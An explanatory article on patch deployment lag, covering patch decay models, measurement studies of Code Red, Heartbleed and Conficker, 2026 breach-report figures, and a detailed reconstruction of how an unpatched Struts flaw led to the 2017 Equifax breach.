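# Patch deployment lag and computer worms that spread faster than people can respond

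## How a software fix gets from its maker to a running machine

Patch lag is the time between the release of a software fix and its installation on a given machine. The makers of operating systems, browsers, databases and the software inside routers and cameras publish fixes constantly, but a fix protects only the machines that have it. Some machines get it within hours, some get it years later, and some run the old software until their owners throw them away. Attackers target machines that don't yet have the fix. Most attackers break into one organisation at a time, but a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, and the fastest worms finished spreading before the people running the machines knew anything was wrong.

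A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability or some other fault. Owners have other defences, such as a firewall that makes the flaw harder to reach. But only a patch or a corrected version eliminates the flaw and leaves the software's functions intact, as Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, the patching manual of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The installed base is all the running copies of a piece of software, whatever their version, and patching is complete only when the patch has reached all of them. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists.

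Publicly known flaws carry a number, such as CVE-2021-44228, so that a maker's notice and a scanning tool can refer to the same flaw. The letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and the digits give the year of assignment and a serial number. PentesterLab's *CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)* lists this example as Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging component Log4j. Under the CVE Program's *Terminology*, numbering authorities issue the numbers, each for its own range of products. Many of these authorities are software makers; others are open-source projects or research groups. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new numbers for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to people searching code with AI. Attackers use only about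 1.4 per cent of the flaws, a share that has stayed stable.

Since attackers use so few flaws, defenders want to know which ones. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and the owner of an affected machine can take a clear action against it, normally installing a patch. A failed attempt on a decoy machine counts as an attack, but scanning for vulnerable machines and researchers' demonstrations do not. In early December 2026 the catalogue held 1,814 flaws, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, a tracker that copies CISA's data.

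### The life of one flaw

Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, divided the life of a flaw into stages and looked for those stages in the records of the CERT Coordination Center, a response group at Carnegie Mellon University to which sites reported break-ins. One of their cases was phf, a small program that came with two 1990s web servers and let visitors look up names, addresses and telephone numbers. The program built a server command from whatever the visitor typed. Its filter against dangerous input missed the newline character, so a visitor who knew this could run any command on the server, usually with the machine's highest privileges.

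Jennifer Myers found the flaw in phf and on 5 February 1996 posted the details to Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws. Over the next few weeks, IBM and two emergency response groups, one American and one Australian, issued notices explaining how to correct it. In June someone released a script that fetched the password file from any server with the flaw, so people with little skill could exploit it. Reported break-ins did not rise much until August, six months after the correction, and continued until November 1998. An administrator who had installed the correction in the first weeks would have been protected against these attacks throughout that period.

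People who find a flaw now more often report it privately to the software's maker and wait, so that the patch and the public announcement come out together. The timeline below shows that order for one flaw on one machine, and the line beneath it shows who controls each interval.

```
birth       discovery  report       patch,        exploit         installation
                                    announcement
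|-----------|----------|------------|-------------|---------------|
            |<-finder->|<-- maker ->|<---- owner of machine ----->|
                                    |<-------- patch lag -------->|

exposure window ..................................|<------------->|
```

Nobody controls how long it takes the maker to learn of a flaw, though a maker who tests thoroughly may shorten that time. The maker then decides how long the work on the patch takes. Once the patch is released, the machine's owner decides when to install it, and this delay is the patch lag. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use the flaw against the machine, from when they have an exploit until the owner installs the patch.

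The exploit does not always appear at the point shown in the diagram. If the owner installs the patch before anyone has an exploit, the machine has a patch lag but no exposure window. With a zero-day, the exploit comes before the patch, so the window opens while the maker is still working on a fix or does not yet know about the problem. Until the patch is available, the owner can only switch off the vulnerable feature or disconnect the machine from the network.

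In all three cases that Arbaugh and colleagues studied, the patch was out at least a month before sites reported break-ins, and they concluded that prompt installation would have prevented almost all of the intrusions. Attackers successfully broke in through BIND, the software that translates internet names into numerical addresses, for six months, even though much of the network depends on it. The evidence is limited because sites chose whether to report, and because the three flaws had the most incidents on record, so a typical flaw may have done less harm. The gap of at least a month also dates from the 1990s. In June 2026, CISA (2026) warned that the use of AI may further narrow the time defenders have between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw.

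Installing a patch closes the flaw but does not undo an earlier break-in. Arbaugh and colleagues therefore distinguished a vulnerable machine, which lacks at least one correction, from a compromised one, which an attacker has already exploited. An intruder who used the flaw may have created another way in, which the patch does not remove. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that CISA's newest patching rule for US federal agencies therefore requires them to check for earlier exploitation when they patch the most serious flaws.

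### The routes by which a patch travels

How long a patch takes to reach a machine depends heavily on whether the software's maker also owns the machine or is separated from its owner by several other firms.

| Where the software runs | Who must act once a patch exists | What tends to hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| On a server that the maker runs, such as web mail | The maker | The maker's own testing |
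| On a phone or in a browser that updates itself | The maker sends the patch; the user may have to restart | Devices that are switched off, short of storage or too old for the new version |
| On a company's server | The company's staff | Testing, scheduled downtime, other work |
| In a library, a ready-made component inside other products | The library's authors, then the maker of each product, then each owner | Makers and owners who do not know that the library is there |
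| In a device with no update route | The owner, who can isolate or replace it | No patch will ever arrive |

Patching is simplest where the maker runs the software itself, because it controls every machine the software runs on and customers need do nothing. Souppaya and Scarfone classify a move to such a service as a transfer of risk. The customer no longer does the patching but depends on the provider to do it diligently. Phones and browsers that update themselves are almost as simple to patch, since the maker starts the update and most users accept it. On many Android phones, however, the phone's manufacturer has to adapt the patch before it can go out, which adds a step.

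A company that runs its own servers has much more to do. In Souppaya and Scarfone's sequence, staff first need to know that they have the software and which version it is. They rank the patch against others, schedule it, download it, check that it is genuine and perhaps test it. Then they distribute and install it, and often restart the machine, because some patches have no effect until then. Afterwards they confirm that the patch has taken effect and keep checking that it stays in place, since restoring a backup can bring the old version back without anyone noticing.

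Some of the delay has good reasons. A server may have only one maintenance period a month. Other programs that exchange data with the patched one may need an update first. In highly regulated sectors where human safety is at stake, a manufacturer may require customers to wait for tests and certification, and an owner who patches without waiting can lose the warranty. Other delay is simply postponement, and the longer it lasts, the more work it creates. New patches often depend on earlier ones, so a company that has skipped a year of routine patches must install those before an emergency one.

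No staff can install every patch at once, and the federal rule, Binding Operational Directive 26-04 of 10 June 2026, now states this openly. Mascellino reports that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and may leave some low-risk ones until a system's next major upgrade. The deadline depends on whether the machine is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether a successful exploit gives partial or total control. The directive replaces two earlier rules. One relied on a general severity score, which does not account for where a particular machine is, and the other set deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalogue. Practitioners welcomed the change, although one doubted that anyone would make sure agencies assess the risk seriously rather than just tick a box.

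Libraries make the chain longer. When Log4j's developers fixed the Log4Shell flaw, their patch did not by itself protect a hospital that had bought a scheduling program containing Log4j. The program's maker had to incorporate the new version and issue its own patch, which the hospital then had to install. If the maker takes three weeks and the hospital two, attackers have five weeks to exploit the published flaw, although the hospital's own patch lag is only two weeks. The hospital may not even know that it is waiting for a patch. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest that buyers use a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components, which some makers supply.

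Some devices will never receive a patch, because the maker has gone out of business, ended support, or never built in a way to update them. The owner can put such a device on a separate part of the network, where fewer machines can connect to it, and should review periodically whether it is still worth keeping. For flaws in the KEV catalogue, however, CISA advises owners to remove a product from the network if it cannot be updated.

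### Why a worm differs from an intruder

The directive's question about automation matters because of worms. An intruder who picks targets has to find an organisation with something worth stealing, break in and explore what is inside, so ten victims take roughly ten times as much work as one. A script of the kind that appeared for phf reduces the skill and labour needed, but a person still starts it and gives it a list of machines to attack.

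Once someone releases a worm, it spreads without further human help. It exploits a flaw on one machine, copies itself there and uses that machine to search for others. The search speeds up in proportion to the number of infected machines, until few vulnerable machines remain or the worm's own traffic clogs the network. An intruder may overlook a small firm's unpatched server for years because the firm has nothing worth stealing, but a worm that tries addresses at random is as likely to find that server as a bank's. One owner's patch lag also endangers others, since the infected server goes on to attack machines elsewhere. A worm can spread this way only through a flaw that can be exploited over a network without a user opening a file or clicking on a link, a property that CISA calls wormability.

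The first large case was the Morris worm of November 1988, named after the graduate student who wrote it. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, the worm infected up to 6,000 of the just over 60,000 computers then on the internet within hours, and university experts needed two days to remove it from most sites. It did no permanent damage, but GAO judged that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

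A fix can fail in two ways. Owners may not install a patch that is available, which is how intruders got into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Or a worm may do its damage before anyone can respond, as Slammer did in 2003, when it reached most of the machines vulnerable to it in about ten minutes. Installing patches sooner helps in both cases because it leaves fewer machines open to attack, but it is too late to start once a worm as fast as Slammer is spreading.

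## How fast the unpatched machines dwindle, and why some remain for years

Because some owners patch at once and others never do, the number of machines open to attack falls steeply at first and then levels off. Researchers often summarise the fall with a half-life, the time in which half of the machines still unpatched become patched. With a half-life of 30 days and nothing else to consider, a flaw would all but disappear within a year. That rarely happens, so the formula also needs a group of machines that never get the patch:

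S(t) = f + (1 − f) · 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the share of machines still unpatched t days after the patch is released, f is the share that never get it, and h is the half-life of the rest in days.

If a flaw affects a million machines, with h = 30 and f = 0.1, the patch never reaches 100,000 of them. Among the other 900,000, the number still unpatched halves every 30 days, to 450,000 after 30 days and 112,500 after 90. Including the 100,000, the total is 550,000 unpatched machines after 30 days and 212,500 after 90. After a year, only about 200 of the 900,000 are still unpatched, so the total is about 100,200.

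| Days after release | Open machines, h = 30, f = 0.1 | Open machines, h = 15, f = 0.1 | Open machines, h = 30, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 550,000 | 325,000 | 525,000 |
| 90 | 212,500 | 114,000 | 168,750 |
| 365 | 100,200 | 100,000 | 50,200 |

Cutting the half-life to 15 days protects another 225,000 machines if an attack comes on day 30. If the attack comes after a year, it protects only about 200 more, and only a smaller f, the share of machines never patched, would protect many more. Measurements from the past 25 years give quite different values for f, and some cast doubt on whether those machines are really never patched.

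### Two bursts of patching

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002, *Code-Red*). It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server for which a patch had been available for a little over three weeks. From 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues checked a random 10,000 of the infected machines each day to see whether they had been patched. In the first week the number of patched machines grew by an average of only 1.5 per cent a day, even though the news covered the worm heavily and experts expected it to start spreading again on 1 August. The patched share of the machines that responded rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm started spreading again.

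Patching rates differed widely by country. By 14 August, about 66 per cent of the infected machines in the United Kingdom had the patch, compared with 20 per cent in Korea and 13 per cent in China. Moore and colleagues blamed poor communication with non-English-speaking countries, although Germany's rate, 56 per cent, was close to Canada's. Some owners probably didn't know they were running a web server. The number of active infected machines rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, which suggests that people were switching off office computers when they went home.

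The survey has a large gap because many machines no longer responded. In five of the ten internet domains with the most infections, more than half of the connection attempts timed out or were refused. Some of those machines may have changed address, been behind a filter or been switched off, so nobody knows how many had the patch.

Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, studied a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that web servers use for encrypted connections. The flaw let an attacker take over the server. OpenSSL's developers announced it and released the fix on 30 July 2002. A colleague had warned Rescorla before publication, so he was able to watch from the first day. He followed 891 servers, found by searching Google for random dictionary words. Twice a day he sent each server a message one byte too long, which patched servers rejected and unpatched servers accepted without harm.

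After one week the owners had fixed 23 per cent of the servers, and after two weeks less than a third. Rescorla fitted a curve to the first four weeks, with V as the percentage still vulnerable after t days:

V = 36 · e^(−0.11t) + 60

The rate of 0.11 a day corresponds to a half-life of 6.3 days, but only for the minority of servers whose owners were going to act at all. The half-life leaves out most of the problem, because the 60 at the end of the formula means that the curve was heading for a floor of 60 per cent.

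On 13 September a worm called Slapper began exploiting the same flaw, and patching started again. This time the share of servers still vulnerable fell towards about a third. (The paper prints the rate of this second decline as 0.008 a day, almost certainly a misprint for 0.08, since the lower rate would have left 55 per cent of the servers open a month later.) Nearly half of the owners who had seemed likely never to patch had only been waiting, or had not paid attention until attacks began. Rescorla concluded that administrators fall into three groups of roughly equal size: those who act on the announcement, those who act once an exploit is circulating, and those who do nothing.

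The version of OpenSSL a server ran and the size of its operator partly predicted whether it would be fixed. Owners fixed about 70 per cent of the servers that had been running the newest version, less than 10 per cent of those running most of the much older versions, and none of those running the oldest. Large hosting companies generally did better than people who ran their own servers. At the largest, 15 per cent of servers were still vulnerable on day 27, compared with 71 per cent among operators with four or fewer servers in the sample. Some of the neglected servers were at universities, government agencies and well-known internet providers, so not all of them were abandoned machines.

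Owners who could not patch immediately could instead turn off the outdated feature that contained the flaw by changing one line in a configuration file and restarting the server. At most ten of the 891 servers showed signs of this at any time. Rescorla thought that most administrators didn't know about the option, because software suppliers failed to say in more than 90 per cent of their notices that only servers with this feature were vulnerable. His floor of 60 per cent comes from one flaw and a modest sample, and a later flaw in the same library turned out very differently.

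### Heartbleed and the owners of many servers

On 7 April 2014 OpenSSL's developers announced Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most visited websites were initially vulnerable. Their first scan, two days after the announcement, found 11.5 per cent still vulnerable, and by 4 June this had fallen to 3.1 per cent. Among all public web servers with encryption, the share fell from 6.0 to 1.9 per cent over the same eight weeks.

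Dividing the 3.1 per cent by the estimates for the first day suggests that between 6 and 13 per cent of the affected popular sites were still vulnerable after eight weeks. That is far better than Rescorla's 60 per cent, but few flaws get as much publicity as Heartbleed did, and popular sites tend to have staff who can patch them. The owners of the 500 most visited sites had all patched within 48 hours. The share of popular sites still vulnerable fell mostly in the first two weeks and barely changed afterwards.

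The vulnerable share of all servers fell suddenly from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent between the afternoons of 22 and 23 April, mainly because a few hosting companies patched large numbers of machines. Two of the three large drops in Rescorla's data also came from hosting companies. A smooth decay curve fits better when many owners decide separately than when one company decides for thousands of machines. In Durumeric and colleagues' first scan, ten networks contained more than half of the vulnerable servers, so persuading ten operators to patch could have achieved more than warning everyone else.

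Warnings did help, though. Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers began contacting the operators of the servers that were still vulnerable, about 150,000 machines. They sent the messages in two waves to compare operators who had been notified with those who had not, and the notified operators patched 47 per cent more. Some of the machines in the flat part of the curve therefore belonged to people who would act once told directly.

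Besides patching a server, owners needed to replace its private key, which an attacker might already have copied, and the certificate issued for that key. About 73 per cent of the servers that were vulnerable on 9 April had the patch a month later, but only about 10 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites had a new certificate. Of the sites that replaced the certificate, 14 per cent kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

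### Forgotten copies on personal computers

Researchers can probe a web server from outside, but a browser or document reader doesn't wait for connections, so they need information from the computer itself. In 2015 Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Attack of the Clones*, used records from 8.4 million Windows computers whose owners ran Symantec's security software and had agreed to share data. The records showed which program files arrived on each computer and when. Over five years the researchers followed 1,593 flaws in ten programs, treating flaws that affected exactly the same versions as one case. Five of the programs show the range:

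| Program | Median days until half the computers had the patch | Median days until 90 per cent had it | Share of cases that reached 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Flash Player | 247 | 689 | 5% |

Firefox's median of 179 days to reach 90 per cent covers only the 39 per cent of cases that got that far. It leaves out the slower cases, which have no date to include, so Firefox's apparent lead over Chrome may be misleading.

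Chrome's numbers also show where the simple formula fails. If half of the remaining computers received the patch every 15 days, 90 per cent would have it after 50 days and 95 per cent after 65. Nappa and colleagues measured 246 and 447 days. The slow computers didn't form a permanent floor, though, since most cases eventually passed 90 per cent. They are better described as part of a mixture of groups with very different half-lives. The fast groups account for most of the decline in the first weeks, and the slow groups make up nearly all the computers still unpatched later. In a study that ends after a month, the slow groups' decline looks like a floor.

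An earlier study had found that 97 per cent of active copies of Chrome were up to date within 21 days. The study counted only browsers that contacted Google's servers, which left out copies that nobody opened. Nappa and colleagues counted every installed copy. Both results can be correct, but outdated copies that nobody opens still matter because an attacker may be able to make the computer run them. In one demonstration, the researchers used a malicious browser add-on to replace Adobe Reader's up-to-date library with an outdated one from elsewhere on the same disk, then exploited the old flaw through a web page.

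One computer can also contain the same flaw several times. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared, and the patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, with a maximum of 118. Half of the computers had Flash both as a browser plug-in and inside a second Adobe product, so an owner who updated the plug-in could easily believe that the computer was fully patched. Printer software sometimes installs an old version of Adobe Reader so that the owner can read the manual. This makes a patched computer vulnerable again, so the number of vulnerable computers can rise as well as fall.

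Even people who work in security took weeks to patch. The researchers identified 369 probable security analysts by the specialised tools on their computers. Across the ten programs, it took an average of 18 days for half of the analysts' machines to be patched, compared with 45 days for all users.

### Conficker after six years

Measuring the slowest part of the decline takes years of data, which few researchers have. Such data come from the Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009 a third of all machines still lacked the patch. Later versions of the worm also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. Infected machines contacted a changing list of internet addresses for instructions, and a group of companies and researchers took control of those addresses and recorded which machines contacted them.

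Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed these records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The criminals had lost control of the worm early on, so the later decline mostly reflected people cleaning or replacing their machines. Infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a fairly constant percentage each week. In the median country the decline was 0.9 per cent a week, or 37 per cent a year, which gives a half-life of about 77 weeks. Annual declines ranged from about 23 per cent in the slowest countries to more than 50 per cent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the study period. At the median rate, it would take almost another five years for that number to fall to 100,000. Asghari told CIO that the remaining victims "might remain infected forever".

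This half-life measures how quickly the worm was removed, which can differ from how quickly machines were patched. A patched machine could still catch Conficker from a USB stick, and Conficker switched off Windows updates and many antivirus programs, so an infected machine could no longer repair itself. The figure is best read as an estimate of how long neglected machines stay in use and neglected. Even so, the researchers found that the infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, the old system that many of the infected machines used.

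Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up programmes in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped remove them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up Conficker faster than others. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on to the providers, who may have ignored it because the worm was no longer doing anything. If so, that was probably a mistake, because about 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more recent and more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records. That figure is approximate because home connections often change address, and a day-by-day comparison gives 6 per cent.

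The effect of a warning probably depends on whether it arrives and whether the recipient knows what to do with it. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the Heartbleed experiment, in which notification worked. Durumeric and colleagues wrote to people who ran servers, about a flaw that had been in the news for weeks, while the national programmes relied on internet providers to contact households about infections that caused no obvious trouble.

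### What the figures for 2026 leave out

Current figures come from telecommunications company Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Its patching figures concern flaws in the KEV catalogue, so owners had good reason to patch quickly. CyberScoop reports that the study's more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median number of these flaws an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16.

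Part of the data came from Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) presents Qualys's own analysis of more than a billion records, where an instance is one case of a flaw that someone has to fix. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalogue, 35 per cent of instances were still open, compared with 27 per cent in 2024. About 9 per cent, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of being closed soon. With these numbers and f = 0.09, the formula gives a half-life of 15 to 16 days.

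Abbasi attributes the decline to volume. Organisations closed more instances than ever, but the total had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. He concludes that manual patching has reached a limit and that companies need to automate it. Qualys sells such automation, and some of the growth could come from more customers or more thorough scanning. In this data, the backlog grew while patching continued at much the same pace, but that doesn't prove people can't patch faster.

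Abbasi also reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure, which looks hard to reconcile with Verizon's 43. The difference may come largely from what each of them counts. A flaw counts as fully patched only when an organisation has dealt with the last affected machine. Suppose an organisation has 20 such machines and each has a half-life of 9 days, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 have the patch by day t is

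(1 − 2^(−t/9))^20

and this reaches one half on day 44. With 1,000 machines it takes about 94 days. A large organisation can therefore patch every machine as promptly as a small one and still take much longer to finish.

Medians are similarly hard to interpret, because they depend on what is being counted. If nine firms with ten machines each take 60 days to patch, and a tenth with 10,000 machines takes 5 days, the median firm takes 60 days but the median machine is patched after 5. A median across flaws would differ from both, because it gives a flaw in an obscure product used by three firms the same weight as one in a browser that everyone has. Machines matter most for the spread of a worm, since each unpatched one is another target. The 60 days matter more to a customer who has entrusted data to one of the small firms.

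Cases still open when a study ends also distort the figures. If organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws, most cases have no completion date, and the median of 43 days presumably describes only the ones that finished. Flaws that appear late in the year also make patching look worse than it is. If every fix took exactly 43 days and flaws appeared evenly over a year, a count on 31 December would list about 12 per cent of them as unfixed, only because 43 days had not yet passed. Nappa and colleagues dealt with this by calculating each day's patching rate only from the machines they could still observe that day. They counted a computer that disappeared from the records as unpatched until its last appearance, then excluded it. Qualys's weekly figures likewise track flaws over time rather than counting them once at the end of the year.

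No such method helps with machines that never appear in the data. Tenable, another company that sells scanning tools, also supplied patching data for the report, according to its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. Organisations that pay for scanning have at least decided to look for their flaws, so those that don't are probably slower to patch. Even a paying customer may have an old server that is missing from its inventory and never scanned. Scanning from outside finds some of these machines, but it misses those behind a firewall and sometimes gives wrong results. Durumeric and colleagues found that their Heartbleed scanner had wrongly reported 6.5 to 10.5 per cent of servers as safe because it recorded a test that timed out as a pass.

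## Why a known flaw stays open inside an organisation: the Equifax breach

A scan from outside can count unpatched machines but can't show why they stay unpatched. The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, is the most useful case for understanding why, because several official investigations reconstructed it almost day by day. Lenders send Equifax information about borrowers, and it sells credit histories to businesses deciding whether to lend, let a flat or hire. The fullest technical account is in GAO's *Data Protection* (2018). GAO relied on documents and statements from Equifax and its security consultant and did not test the company's controls itself, so the account is largely Equifax's own version of events. However, it is based on server logs that the attackers had not damaged or erased.

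### From the warning to the theft

On 7 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications, announced a flaw that let outsiders run commands on a server, and a corrected version was available. The next day US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, warned Equifax. On 9 March Equifax's vulnerability team forwarded the warning to an internal mailing list and asked the owners of affected applications to patch within 48 hours, according to the timeline in Surfing Complexity's *The Equifax breach report* (2018), a blogger's critique of the later congressional report. This stated deadline was shorter than the three days US federal agencies now have to patch the most dangerous flaws.

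The notification failed first. The mailing list was out of date, so the message never reached the people who would have had to patch Equifax's online dispute portal, where consumers uploaded documents to challenge errors in their credit reports. Staff were installing the Struts patch elsewhere in the company, but nobody had identified the portal as a system that needed it.

Equifax's next safeguard was a scan of its network for the flaw, about a week after the announcement. The scan did not find the flaw on the portal, which Surfing Complexity attributes to the directory in which the scan ran. A scan that misses a vulnerable server can do more harm than no scan, because staff may take the result as proof that patching is finished.

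On 10 March, before Equifax's 48-hour patching deadline had passed, unidentified people scanned its systems for the flaw and found the portal. They then used a ready-made exploit to enter it and confirmed that they could run commands, but took no data. GAO does not date this first entry, so it is unclear whether meeting the deadline would have prevented it. The theft began on 13 May, 67 days after the public announcement and 63 days after the deadline. GAO describes the theft as a separate incident, and the intruders may have been different people. Installing the patch at any time in those two months would probably have kept them out, unless the earlier intruders had left another way in.

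Once inside the portal, the attackers could send queries to other systems because Equifax had not isolated its databases from one another. They found a data store that held personal information and unencrypted usernames and passwords for other databases. They used those credentials to get into 48 databases unrelated to the portal, in addition to the portal's own three. They ran about 9,000 queries, nearly 120 a day. Normal operations needed far fewer, but Equifax had set no limit on how often anyone could query a database.

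The attackers took the data out in small portions over encrypted connections, which looked like ordinary web traffic. Equifax had installed a device to inspect such traffic, but the digital certificate it needed had expired, so it let encrypted traffic through uninspected. GAO puts the expiry about ten months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a summary of a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff, says the certificate went unrenewed for 19 months. The two dates don't match even if the committee counted up to the day of discovery, but both fall long before the attackers arrived. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains.

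On 29 July, after about 76 days, an administrator replaced the certificate during routine checks and recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax took the portal offline the next day. Its arrangement had kept legitimate traffic flowing when the device's certificate expired, but it also meant that nobody noticed the failure. If the device had blocked all traffic instead, someone would have noticed within hours.

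The official figures for the damage differ slightly. GAO counts at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly a million elsewhere. The House Oversight Committee gives 148 million, or 56 per cent of American adults, up from the 143 million Equifax first announced. The committee's count of 48 databases excludes the portal's own three, which bring the total to 51.

### Whether one missed patch caused the breach

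Equifax first tried to blame a single technician, but House investigators rejected that explanation, according to Engadget's *House committee says Equifax data breach was 'entirely preventable'* (2018). The company also fired a senior vice president, Graeme Payne, ostensibly for failing to forward the alert. Payne objected that a company could not sensibly rely on executives to pass every warning down three or four layers of management.

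Payne's testimony, which Surfing Complexity quotes at length, suggests that the trouble began well before anyone sent the email. Equifax's patching policy called for each system to have a business owner, an application owner and a system owner, and required the system owner to apply patches. When investigators asked who held these roles for the portal, Payne said that the roles had not been formally assigned and offered his best guesses. Updating the mailing list would have been hard because no record showed whose names belonged on it.

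Equifax also had no complete inventory of its software. Security staff could not look up which applications contained Struts, so they relied on the recipients of the email to recognise their own systems. When they heard nothing about the portal, they could not tell whether someone had patched it, whether it didn't use Struts, or whether nobody had read the message. The scan should have answered this, but without an inventory they could not check whether it had missed any systems.

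One gap in the records can defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 vulnerable servers, its mailing list misses the people in charge of 100 of them, and its scan also misses 100. If the two failures are independent, about ten servers escape both safeguards and stay unpatched, but if both miss the same servers, 100 do. Old systems without a clear owner are likely to be missed by both, so a second safeguard may add much less protection than it appears to.

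Equifax had known about these weaknesses for two years. A 2015 internal audit concluded that "systems were not patched in a timely manner". According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*, the auditors found a backlog of more than 8,500 unpatched flaws. They also found that the company had no full inventory and relied on an honour system, trusting staff to install patches without checking that they had. Several of these problems remained when the Struts warning arrived, and Equifax had not repeated the audit.

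The attackers got in through the unpatched portal, but other faults let them take so much data. Those faults would have mattered just as much if the attackers had entered through a zero-day.

| Missing safeguard | What it would probably have changed |
|---|---|
| Inventory of software and components | Security staff could have found the portal in March |
| A named system owner | One person would have had to report the patch as installed |
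| A reliable check after patching | Staff would have seen in March that the portal was still vulnerable |
| Separation between databases | Attackers could have reached only the portal's three databases |
| Protected passwords | The 48 other databases would have been harder to open |
| A valid inspection certificate | Equifax might have noticed the theft in May, not at the end of July |
| A limit on database queries | The theft would have been slower, or an alarm might have stopped it |

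The first three rows concern the patch, and the other four concern the damage. Fixing only the first three would have protected Equifax from this flaw but left it almost as exposed to the next flaw that attackers found first. If it had fixed only the last four, someone would probably still have broken into the portal, but the breach might have exposed only a fraction of the records.

The House report calls the breach "entirely preventable". Surfing Complexity objects that this is hindsight. Once investigators know how a breach happened, every shortcoming looks like an obvious warning, but many successful companies have old software, late projects and unclear responsibilities. The portal belonged to a system first built in the 1970s. Around August 2016, Equifax began bringing the system into line with the payment card industry's security standard. The work was due to finish in August 2017,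 but it proved more complicated than expected and fell behind. The investigators don't appear to have interviewed the three employees whom Payne guessed were responsible, so how they understood their duties remains unknown.

The objection is fair about the old software, because replacing it was slow and risky and nobody could have known which delay would matter. It is weaker against the findings on patching, because the auditors recorded theirs two years before the breach. The subcommittee also compared Equifax with its two main competitors, Experian and TransUnion, which kept inventories and used software to verify that patches were installed. Neither suffered a breach through the Struts flaw. Two companies are a small comparison group, and luck may have played a part, but they show that a large credit bureau could take these precautions in 2017.

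### What holds up patches elsewhere

Equifax's staff missed a system they should have patched, but administrators elsewhere often know about a patch and put it off. For *Keepers of the Machines* (2019), Li, Rogers and colleagues surveyed 102 US system administrators and interviewed 17, nearly all of whom had also taken the survey. Of the 80 who said how many machines they managed, 68 managed at least 100 and 22 managed more than 1,000.

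The administrators had trouble at every stage of an update, starting with finding out that it existed. No single source listed all the updates they needed, and the information they found was often not very useful. They also struggled to test and install updates on time and to recover when an update caused errors. Managers' policies and decisions sometimes helped and sometimes got in the way. Li and colleagues recruited largely through Reddit and a professional conference, so their participants were probably more engaged than most administrators. They warn against reading their counts as measures of how common a problem is. They also cite an older survey of 50 administrators in which nearly 70 per cent had refrained from installing updates.

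Testing takes time because a company's programs depend on one another. A toolkit such as Struts is built into an application, so installing the corrected version may mean rebuilding the application and checking that everything still works. A good test needs a separate system that closely resembles the real one, which many organisations don't have. This caution is reasonable because a faulty patch, like an attack, can stop a business.

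Old, custom-built systems make every step harder. Payne said that replacing the portal's system was time-consuming and risky, and that the company was lucky to still have some of the original developers. Without them, even a small change might have been dangerous, because nobody would have known what depended on it. He said the company was replacing the system mainly because it was hard to maintain, and that security was a secondary concern. A company in this position may postpone small updates because it expects a full replacement, which may then also be late.

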